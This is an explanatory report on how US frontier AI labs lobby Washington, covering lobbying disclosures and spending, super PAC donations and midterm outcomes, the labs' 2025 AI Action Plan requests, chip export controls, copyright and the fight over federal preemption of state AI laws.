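# US frontier AI labs' federal policy positions and lobbying

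## How do AI labs lobby Washington, and how much do they spend?

Six US companies build most of the country's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; Microsoft; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has belonged to the rocket maker SpaceX since February 2026. They lobby different parts of the federal government for different things. Congress writes the laws, and the White House sets AI policy by executive order. The Department of Commerce runs export controls, which limit selling or sending goods and technology abroad. These controls apply to advanced AI chips and can apply to models. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI systems and sets terms for their use.

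Much of the argument in Congress is about preemption, where federal law overrides state law, because several states have their own AI laws and Congress has not yet passed a general one. Critics of the labs also warn of regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by burdening smaller rivals.

The labs, and the people who run and fund them, spend money on federal policy mainly by paying lobbyists to talk to officials and by giving to groups that campaign for or against candidates. Each kind of spending has its own disclosure rules, and some donors spend far more on elections than on lobbying.

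### What a lobbying filing counts

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that lobby the federal government must file a report every quarter. A company with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the subjects and bills it raised, the houses of Congress and agencies it contacted, the lobbyists involved, and any government posts that new lobbyists used to hold. Anthropic (2026), for example, reported $1,560,000 for the first quarter of 2026 and named seven lobbyists, three of them new. One of the new lobbyists had been the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had worked at the Defense Department and then for a member of the House.

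Companies need not split the totals in their lobbying filings by subject, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* points out, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its total went on AI. They also need not state which side they took, so "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence" could describe lobbying for a bill or against it. Advisers who do not register as lobbyists for a client disclose nothing about that client. For example, Bloomberg Government reports that TurbineOne, a defence AI company, pays the firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its AI messaging. Forbes Tate has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so those fees do not appear in any lobbying filing. The form also offers three accounting methods, two of which use definitions from the tax code, so two companies' totals may not cover exactly the same activities.

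Adding lobbying firms' reported income to their clients' reported expenses can count the same money twice. An outside firm registers separately for each client, as Fierce Government Relations (*Lobbying Registration*) and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid (*Lobbying Registration*) did for Anthropic in late 2025, and each quarter it reports what the client paid it as income. The client's own expense figure is meant to include those fees. If Anthropic pays a firm $50,000, both reports include that payment, and adding them together counts it as $100,000.

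Legis1, a lobbying tracker, counted $620,000 in payments from Anthropic to the firm Aquia Group since March 2023, and smaller amounts to two other firms. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put Anthropic's spending at $1.18 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.1 million in the fourth, but Anthropic reported $1.01 million and $840,000 in its own filings. Double counting would explain the difference. Amended reports can also distort totals, because a correction replaces the original but both stay in the databases.

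### What the labs report

The table uses the companies' own reports and leaves out those filed by their outside lobbying firms. Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from its filings, as listed by Legilist, a lobbying database. OpenAI's quarterly figures for 2024 and most of 2025 come from the website Ithildin. Ithildin is not an authoritative source, but its quarterly figures and the $890,000 that OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) gives for the last quarter of 2025 add up exactly to the site's total of $5.01 million since late 2023. OpenAI's figure for the first quarter of 2026 comes from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group.

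*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites Bloomberg's 2025 totals for the bigger companies. The quarterly figures for 2026 come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

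**Reported federal lobbying expenses, in millions of dollars**

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | – | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google | – | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | – | 9.36 | about 2.4 | 2.69 | – |
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 | – |
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.20 | – |

*A dash means that none of these sources gives a figure. Microsoft's first quarter is worked back from the 13% rise that The Next Web reports for the second.*

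Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, about five and a half times as much. OpenAI's started higher, at $560,000, and roughly doubled. Meta still spent three times as much as Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, even though Meta's spending fell 15% that quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about a fifth of the five companies' total.

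Total lobbying spending overstates how much the big companies lobby on AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and European technology rules, and their totals include all of these. Almost everything Anthropic lists relates to AI. It is quite possible that Anthropic now spends as much on AI policy as Google does, but the filings don't show whether it does.

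Published figures for Google's lobbying spending differ. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, reports $5.3 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the second quarter of 2026. Axios reports $3.57 million for Google in the same quarter. Google files through more than one legal entity, and Bloomberg Government combines three of them in its count, so the larger figure probably includes filers that the smaller one omits. The 2025 total in the table appears to use the narrower measure. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives about $6.5 million for Google in the first half of 2026 and describes that as in line with earlier years.

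xAI has no row. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes SpaceX as a company built partly on lucrative government contracts and a satellite network, which give it plenty to lobby about besides AI. If SpaceX reports for the merged business in one filing, the rules do not oblige it to separate xAI's share. The subjects listed might show that SpaceX had lobbied on AI, but not how much it had spent doing so. Neither Axios in its quarterly tallies nor Issue One in its count of six leading companies includes xAI.

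### The $7.5 million puzzle

One widely quoted figure for the third quarter of 2026 does not fit the table. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But the companies' own figures for that quarter total $4.42 million ($1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.2 million for OpenAI and $1.25 million for Nvidia), which leaves about $1.7 million unexplained.

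There is a similar gap a year earlier. POGO's reported 61% rise from the third quarter of 2025 implies a total of about $4.7 million for that quarter, while the companies' own reports add up to about $3.8 million. A gap in both periods suggests that POGO counted more broadly rather than made a mistake, most likely by adding the outside firms' reports to the companies' own. Later amendments could explain some of the difference.

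Comparing the $7.5 million with the $4.42 million therefore doesn't show that spending rose by 70%. If the companies' own expenses rose by POGO's figure of 23%, the three together would have reported about $5.4 million, but that is only an estimate and can't be broken down by company.

### What the filings list

Anthropic's reports are unusually detailed. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists twelve numbered bills, the annual defence authorisation act and the federal budget. Several of the bills concern export controls, including the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Others deal with military uses of AI, children's safety online and the effect of AI on jobs. The report also has separate entries for distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), energy infrastructure, health care and AI oversight.

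The report also lists defence procurement, "supply chain risk" and "acceptable use policy", which are terms from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But Anthropic does not list the Defense Department among the bodies it lobbied. It listed only Congress and the White House in the first quarter, and added Commerce and Treasury in the second. Axios found that other AI and chip companies visited the Defense and Justice Departments in the third quarter of 2025.

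OpenAI discloses much less. Its report for the last quarter of 2025 names no bills. It lists the subjects as artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy, and the bodies lobbied as Congress, the White House and the Departments of Commerce and Labor. Axios found nearly the same list in the second quarter of 2026. The law evidently allows both detailed and general reports, so the length of a company's list is a poor guide to how much it lobbied.

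For the other three, Axios describes broader agendas:

- Meta lobbied on privacy, encryption, cross-border data flows and AI in the first quarter of 2026, and in the second on child safety online, AI transparency and energy infrastructure.
- Google's subjects in the first quarter included children's online safety, copyright, chips and AI training for workers.
- Microsoft covered AI in education, tax, digital trade, software patents, cloud computing and copyright.

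By the third quarter the AI labs had taken up antitrust law too, according to Gold.

Issue One counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026 and 324 in the second, more than one for every two members of Congress. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all those registered federally, worked on AI issues in 2025. Some represented groups that opposed the labs on some issues, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies. It paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government.

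### Company money and personal money in elections

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Both companies and individuals can give to one. News reports often call a super PAC "OpenAI-linked" or "Anthropic-backed" without saying who gave the money, and the two labels describe different things.

In February 2026, Anthropic donated $20 million of company money to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). It gave another $20 million in late July, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, who names the recipient as Public First Action. Together, the two payments are more than five times what Anthropic reported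 spending on lobbying from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026, and more than Meta spent on lobbying in 2025.

OpenAI's connection to super PACs is through individual donors. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among its biggest donors. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government. The Brockmans gave their own money, so their donations are evidence of what Brockman wants and only indirectly of what OpenAI wants.

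Anthropic also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC. Employees fund it voluntarily and can each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Industry-wide totals tend to blur these distinctions. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given ahead of the midterms to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. That sum combines gifts from developers, which the report says include OpenAI and Anthropic, with gifts from individuals such as Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In April, Issue One had already counted more than $190 million going to tech companies' super PACs. Since the earlier total is larger, the two groups cannot be counting the same things.

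Even reported committee spending can be hard to trace. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal election records for The Intercept. According to a summary of the findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that one watchdog alleges breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

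### How their candidates fared

The two networks spent more on the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district than on any other race. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's main AI safety law. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The Intercept puts the total for both sides at $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent in the primaries.

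Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to call the result a victory for light regulation. Bores told The Intercept that all the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

Leading the Future was more careful after that. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, The Intercept found. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

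The broader verdict that AI "lost the midterms" is based partly on the cryptocurrency industry's spending. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that super PACs from the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. Cryptocurrency interests supplied about $170 million of the $250 million and spent $58.6 million on three defeats alone, according to White's later *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). The AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats.

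A super PAC's win rate is weak evidence of whether its spending worked. One that backs safe incumbents will win nearly all its races without having changed any of them, and the Republicans Leading the Future backed in close races were running in a year when Democrats took control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The money may have bought goodwill among members who were going to win anyway, which election returns can't measure. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

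## What did the labs ask for in their 2025 AI Action Plan submissions?

Three days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for public comments in February and accepted them until March 15. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research and helped run the comment process, has posted 10,068 of the responses.

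Anthropic (2025) sent its submission on March 6. OpenAI's is a March 13 letter from its vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025). Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is also dated March 13. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) quote Meta's and Microsoft's submissions in *The People Have Spoken*, a review for the Harvard Kennedy School.

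There is no known submission from xAI. Carvão and colleagues do not list it among the sixteen big technology companies whose responses they read closely, and press roundups of the submissions don't mention it. xAI may still have sent one that went unnoticed among the many responses. Elon Musk was a senior adviser to Trump at the time, so he had little need for a public comment to reach the White House.

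### OpenAI's offer on state laws

OpenAI proposed a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the federal government access to their models and information about them in return for relief from some state laws. The Department of Commerce would run the scheme, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up there to test models. Companies would then have a single "front door" to the government.

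The government would be able to test models on secure federal premises and learn about new risks and capabilities from the models' developers. It would also compare American models with foreign ones, check foreign models for back doors, and coordinate technical standards for protecting frontier models. Companies would get classified threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security".

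OpenAI cited the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year to show why companies needed relief. That number is a poor measure of the burden on OpenAI, because the bills were only proposals and dealt with AI in general, while the promised relief covered only rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's one example of such a rule, California's SB 1047, never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it the previous September.

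Lehane also concedes in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so OSTP could not deliver the main thing OpenAI wanted. The White House could have started the testing on its own authority, but the companies would have been cooperating without getting preemption in return. Congress could have granted preemption and attached compulsory duties, but then the arrangement would no longer have been fully voluntary.

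OpenAI didn't specify how much a company would have to share to earn its protection, or what would happen if a test found something dangerous. Earlier voluntary promises had mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on their promises to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is close to the subject OpenAI wanted states not to regulate.

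Google and Meta asked for preemption but offered nothing as specific in return. Google wanted federal legislation to override state laws on frontier models, and Meta complained of an "unworkable regulatory environment". TechNet, an industry lobbying group, wanted a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development until national standards existed, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025).

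### Copyright

Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without a licence. Several AI developers were already in court over whether it covers training a model.

Meta made the boldest request, an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. Such an order would have given judges the administration's view, but fair use is defined by statute and the courts decide how it applies.

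OpenAI argued that fair use already protects training on copyrighted works, because models learn patterns from the works and do not replicate them for the public. It asked the government to weigh in on lawsuits where necessary, resist foreign copyright rules and make more government data available. Google wanted to preserve fair use and exceptions for text and data mining, arguing that licensing negotiations are long and unpredictable. It also said that training has no significant impact on rightsholders, which many rightsholders dispute. Microsoft asked for access to government and other publicly funded data.

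More than 400 Hollywood figures told the administration that AI companies should negotiate licences as other industries do, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

### OpenAI's China argument

OpenAI connected its requests on state law and copyright with an argument about China:

1. States can enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
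2. Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work whatever American law requires.
3. State rules and copyright limits therefore slow American labs but not Chinese ones, and so hand China an advantage.

The claim about enforcement is largely right. A state can fine a company in San Francisco much more easily than one in Hangzhou. It can do little about a Chinese model that people download and run themselves, but it can still act against American firms that host Chinese models. Chinese labs also face rules at home. Since 2023 China has required security assessments for many public chatbots, and OpenAI itself pointed out that Chinese law makes DeepSeek hand over user data on demand. OpenAI did not compare the total burden in each country, which is what matters.

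OpenAI offered little evidence for its prediction about training data beyond saying that there was "little doubt". The prediction is plausible, but Lehane also thought Chinese developers probably already had all the same data. If so, stricter American copyright rules would give them nothing new, and any harm could come only from American labs losing data or having to pay for it.

Sag (2025) makes a better case for OpenAI's request in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, because it rests on what other countries permit rather than on a guess about what Chinese firms will get away with. Sag urged the administration to affirm fair use for training. A copyright scholar who had worked with Peter Yu to compare the law in different countries, Sag found an "international equilibrium" on AI training, though not a full consensus.

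The weakest part of OpenAI's argument is its conclusion that the race would be "effectively over" if American companies lost fair use while Chinese developers had unlimited data. This leaves out the option of paying for data, and Platformer called it absurd to suggest that licensing fees would immediately lose the US the race. Licences would cost money and time, and would probably hurt start-ups more than OpenAI. But chips, power and researchers also matter, and OpenAI's own list of China's advantages begins with the state's ability to marshal such resources.

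The argument would also count against nearly every American law, including any federal AI law that replaced the state ones, because such laws bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones. Harm to American companies' ability to compete with China should be weighed against a rule's benefits, and OpenAI didn't weigh the benefits.

Platformer also objected that OpenAI and Meta cited DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had wanted before anyone had heard of the company. DeepSeek had released R1, a free model that came close to the best American ones, in January 2025. The dates support the objection in OpenAI's case, since Lehane writes that the proposals derive from or update OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, which first came out a week before R1. Platformer's author disclosed having a boyfriend who worked at Anthropic and a podcast at the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, but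 neither affects the dates.

The best reply is that new events can strengthen the case for an old request. OpenAI's argument depends on a close race, and R1 was good evidence of one. R1 helped Meta's argument even more. Meta releases the weights of its Llama models and feared export controls on them. Once a strong Chinese model was free to download, such controls would mostly have ceded the market for open models to DeepSeek. Platformer countered that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. That is a real drawback of openness, but withholding Llama would do less to prevent it after DeepSeek's release. The reply is weaker for OpenAI, because R1 showed that Chinese labs were close but not that state laws or copyright had anything to do with it.

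### Testing models and protecting labs

Anthropic drew a different lesson from R1. It concluded that the government needed to be able to quickly test new models, whether foreign or American, because its own early tests found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was clearly malicious.

Anthropic's submission begins with a forecast that AI could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines as soon as late 2026 or 2027. To prepare, Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop national security tests with the labs and the intelligence agencies, and give the testers classified computing facilities.

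Anthropic argued that developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. Carvão and colleagues describe this as advocating mandatory evaluations, which is stronger than what Anthropic wrote.

Anthropic also wanted help protecting labs from theft, because anyone who steals a model's weights benefits from chips that export controls were meant to deny them. It asked for channels to share threat intelligence, faster security clearances and new NIST security standards for the computing clusters that train and run models.

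The final pages of Anthropic's submission are about the economy. Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to ask people and businesses how they use AI, and the White House to study how AI might change the tax base. Anthropic closed by urging the administration to encourage companies to disclose more about their testing and security. It made no requests about state law or copyright anywhere in the submission, although a group of authors was suing it over its training data at the time.

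Google also wanted the government to evaluate frontier models, but on a voluntary basis. It proposed that a developer's home government should do the testing and that other countries should accept the results. It opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets, and it opposed holding developers responsible for misuse by their customers. Microsoft wanted proper funding for NIST.

OpenAI's submission uses the word "safety" at least three times, not once as Platformer reported. One use is in the name of the AI Safety Institute, and the other two are about promoting American interests and "pro-growth" policies abroad, so Platformer's point about tone still holds.

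### Chips and open models

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. The labs' requests about the rule fit their businesses fairly well.

Google, which sells cloud computing around the world, complained that the rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, with China still in the bottom one, but move more countries into the top tier and remove the caps on how much computing power each country could buy.

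Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip exports. Under the rule, buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic thought this encouraged smuggling and asked for a lower threshold, but did not propose a number. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

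Its most specific request was for controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China and that fell outside the existing limits. The H20 is worse than the H100 for a model's initial training but very good at generating text, which reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) requires in huge quantities. OpenAI's submission suggested that the government could extend controls to chips for reinforcement learning and for running models at large scale, which seems to describe the H20, though the submission never names it.

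Meta and Anthropic also disagreed about model weights. Meta opposed export controls on open weights, while Anthropic, which does not release its own, wanted restrictions on "certain model weights".

### Power and government purchasing

On energy, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all asked for faster permits and a better grid. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by then. Google cited a forecast that AI data centres worldwide would need nearly 40 gigawatts more in 2026 than in 2024.

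OpenAI made the longest list of requests. It proposed special economic zones with exemptions from environmental review, and a National Transmission Highway Act to build power lines, gas pipelines and fibre. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put some orders ahead of others, to get turbines and transformers to data centres sooner.

All five labs wanted the government to use more AI. Anthropic suggested finding every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and adding AI to it. OpenAI complained that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. It suggested a faster route for suppliers that meet certain criteria, which could include having their own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. That criterion would suit OpenAI and exclude many smaller suppliers.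 Google criticised "legacy" vendors and the bundling of software, probably with Microsoft in mind. Meta wanted agencies to use open models, and Microsoft wanted defence and intelligence agencies to adopt American ones.

### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House published the Plan on July 23, 2025. It has more than 90 recommendations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*. Agencies or Congress would have to act on these recommendations. "Adopted" in the table means the Plan recommends something close to the request.

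| Request | Who asked | July 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Partly adopted: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, but no preemption |
| Relief from state law in return for voluntary cooperation | OpenAI | Ignored |
| Federal testing of frontier models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Adopted, through the renamed AI Safety Institute |
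| Controls on the H20 | Anthropic | Ignored in the Plan, and rejected by the administration that month |
| Support for open models | Meta | Adopted |
| Fair use for AI training | Meta, OpenAI, Google | Ignored |
| Faster permits for power and data centres | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Adopted |
| A target of 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Anthropic | Ignored |
| More government use of AI | All five | Adopted |

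Some of the follow-through was quick. Trump signed an order promoting AI exports on the day the Plan came out, and by October the Commerce Department was asking companies how to run the resulting programme (Federal Register, 2025). In September the government's purchasing agency, GSA (2025), announced an arrangement to make Llama easier for every federal agency to use. Trump returned to state laws in December with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), but an order cannot replace the act of Congress mentioned in OpenAI's footnote.

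It is hard to tell how much the submissions influenced the Plan. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that "Big Tech interests" had written it, but said so before the Plan was public. The labs had also tailored their requests to an administration whose views they knew. OpenAI and Google quoted Vice President Vance, and OpenAI endorsed financing ideas the administration had already proposed.

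Anthropic said in July that many of the Plan's recommendations "reflect" its submission. But Anthropic's summary of the Plan's section on government adoption reuses phrases from its March submission, which makes the Plan and the submission look more alike. The administration might well have backed faster permits and more government use of AI without hearing from any lab.

### Chips and copyright after the Plan

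In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences for H20 sales to China, as Anthropic wanted, but it reversed course in July, shortly before the Plan came out. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Anthropic replied that China would pursue self-reliance anyway, and that no Chinese-made chip could match the H20's memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model can run. The Commerce Department had abandoned the diffusion rule in May, so the requests to tighten or loosen its tiers no longer mattered.

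The policy then moved further from what Anthropic wanted. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The following month, the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to allow these sales. Anthropic's lobbying reports show that it has since taken the issue to Congress.

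The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) points out that the Plan did not address copyright in AI training, despite the developers' requests. In a speech the day the Plan was released, Trump sided with the labs, saying they could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from, but the speech did not change the law.

Courts had already begun to rule on whether AI training is fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but suggested that authors with better evidence of harm to their sales would often win cases over training without permission.

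Anthropic's settlement covered pirated copies, not a licence to train, so it is an imperfect test of OpenAI's warning about the AI race. Still, Anthropic paid a very large copyright bill and remained one of the leading labs. Trial court rulings do not bind other courts, and Google and Microsoft were still lobbying on copyright in early 2026.

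## What do the labs want federal AI law to do, and should it override state law?

Only Congress can override state AI laws wholesale. In May 2025, two months after the labs sent in their Action Plan submissions, the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a ten-year moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. Criminal law and many general laws would still have applied. The bill set no federal AI rules to replace the state ones.

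### The moratorium

The Senate was using a budget procedure that excludes provisions not mainly about money, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated it down to five years with exemptions for laws on matters such as child safety, then decided the exemptions were too weak and abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority once the deal had collapsed, so the margin overstates how many senators objected to preemption itself.

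OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be very difficult, and asked for one light federal framework. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were pressing for the ten-year ban. INCOMPAS, a trade association, argued for the ban in public rather than the companies themselves. But Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said that bans on regulation would hold the technology back. Elon Musk campaigned against the whole bill because of its effect on the federal debt, so his opposition is not evidence of xAI's view of the ban.

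Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the moratorium in the New York Times, saying it would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. He wanted Congress to require frontier developers to disclose how they test their models, and accepted that this federal standard could then replace state laws.

### The second attempt and the December order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried, with Trump's support, to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence authorisation act, but they gave up in early December. Lobbying filings don't show which labs wanted the preemption provision, because companies lobby on that act for many reasons.

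Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws on December 11. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state ones, but not on child safety, data centre infrastructure or states' own purchasing of AI.

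NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, welcomed the order, though some members may not have agreed with all of it. The order's legal force is limited because the task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The most obvious argument, that one state's rules burden trade between states, became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs.

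The White House has since sent Congress its legislative proposal. The proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

### The case for one national rule

The burden of differing state laws is easiest to judge from the three that cover frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require them to do so within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

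A lab can comply with all three state laws by following the strictest rule on each point, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours and commissioning the Illinois audit once a year. The definitions are harder to handle, because lawyers must check whether the same event counts as an incident in each state, and check again whenever a legislature amends its law. This legal work adds real costs, but the New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and they can afford it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* notes that Anthropic supported all three laws.

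The complaint is stronger for state laws on hiring, insurance or chatbots, which can also bind small companies that only use AI. There is also a democratic argument for a national rule. Labs rarely build a separate model for one state, so California's legislature can in effect set policy for people who can't vote in its elections. Defenders of state laws reply that big states have long influenced national markets, for example through car emissions rules, and that Congress can replace any of these laws by passing a better one.

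A more basic problem with preemption without a federal standard is that it removes existing rules without replacing them. Supporters of the moratorium answered that fraud, negligence and discrimination law would still apply, and that a pause would give Congress time to act. But these laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, while the frontier laws require companies to disclose risks beforehand. A pause would also weaken the industry's main reason to accept a federal law, since companies would already have relief from state rules.

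The case for preemption is therefore good only where federal law imposes similar duties and someone can update them. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argues that a government overriding state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

### Early access to new models

While Congress debated, the administration relied on voluntary cooperation. On June 2, 2026, Trump issued an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their new models before release. The White House wanted to strengthen the country's cyber defences as models got better at finding software flaws. The signed order allowed 30 days for the voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The article quotes Politico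 calling the change a victory for the industry, but that description doesn't show which companies asked for it.

The order gave officials until August 1 to work out the details. The Information reported that the White House invited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others to review the finished framework a few days after the deadline. The companies at the meeting, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the framework, but the administration decided not to publish it.

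Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together how the framework works. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, although a person familiar with the briefing said that it defines neither term clearly. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests may be classified. A developer can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the government keeps the model in a secure environment, and the developer's staff may have limited access to it.

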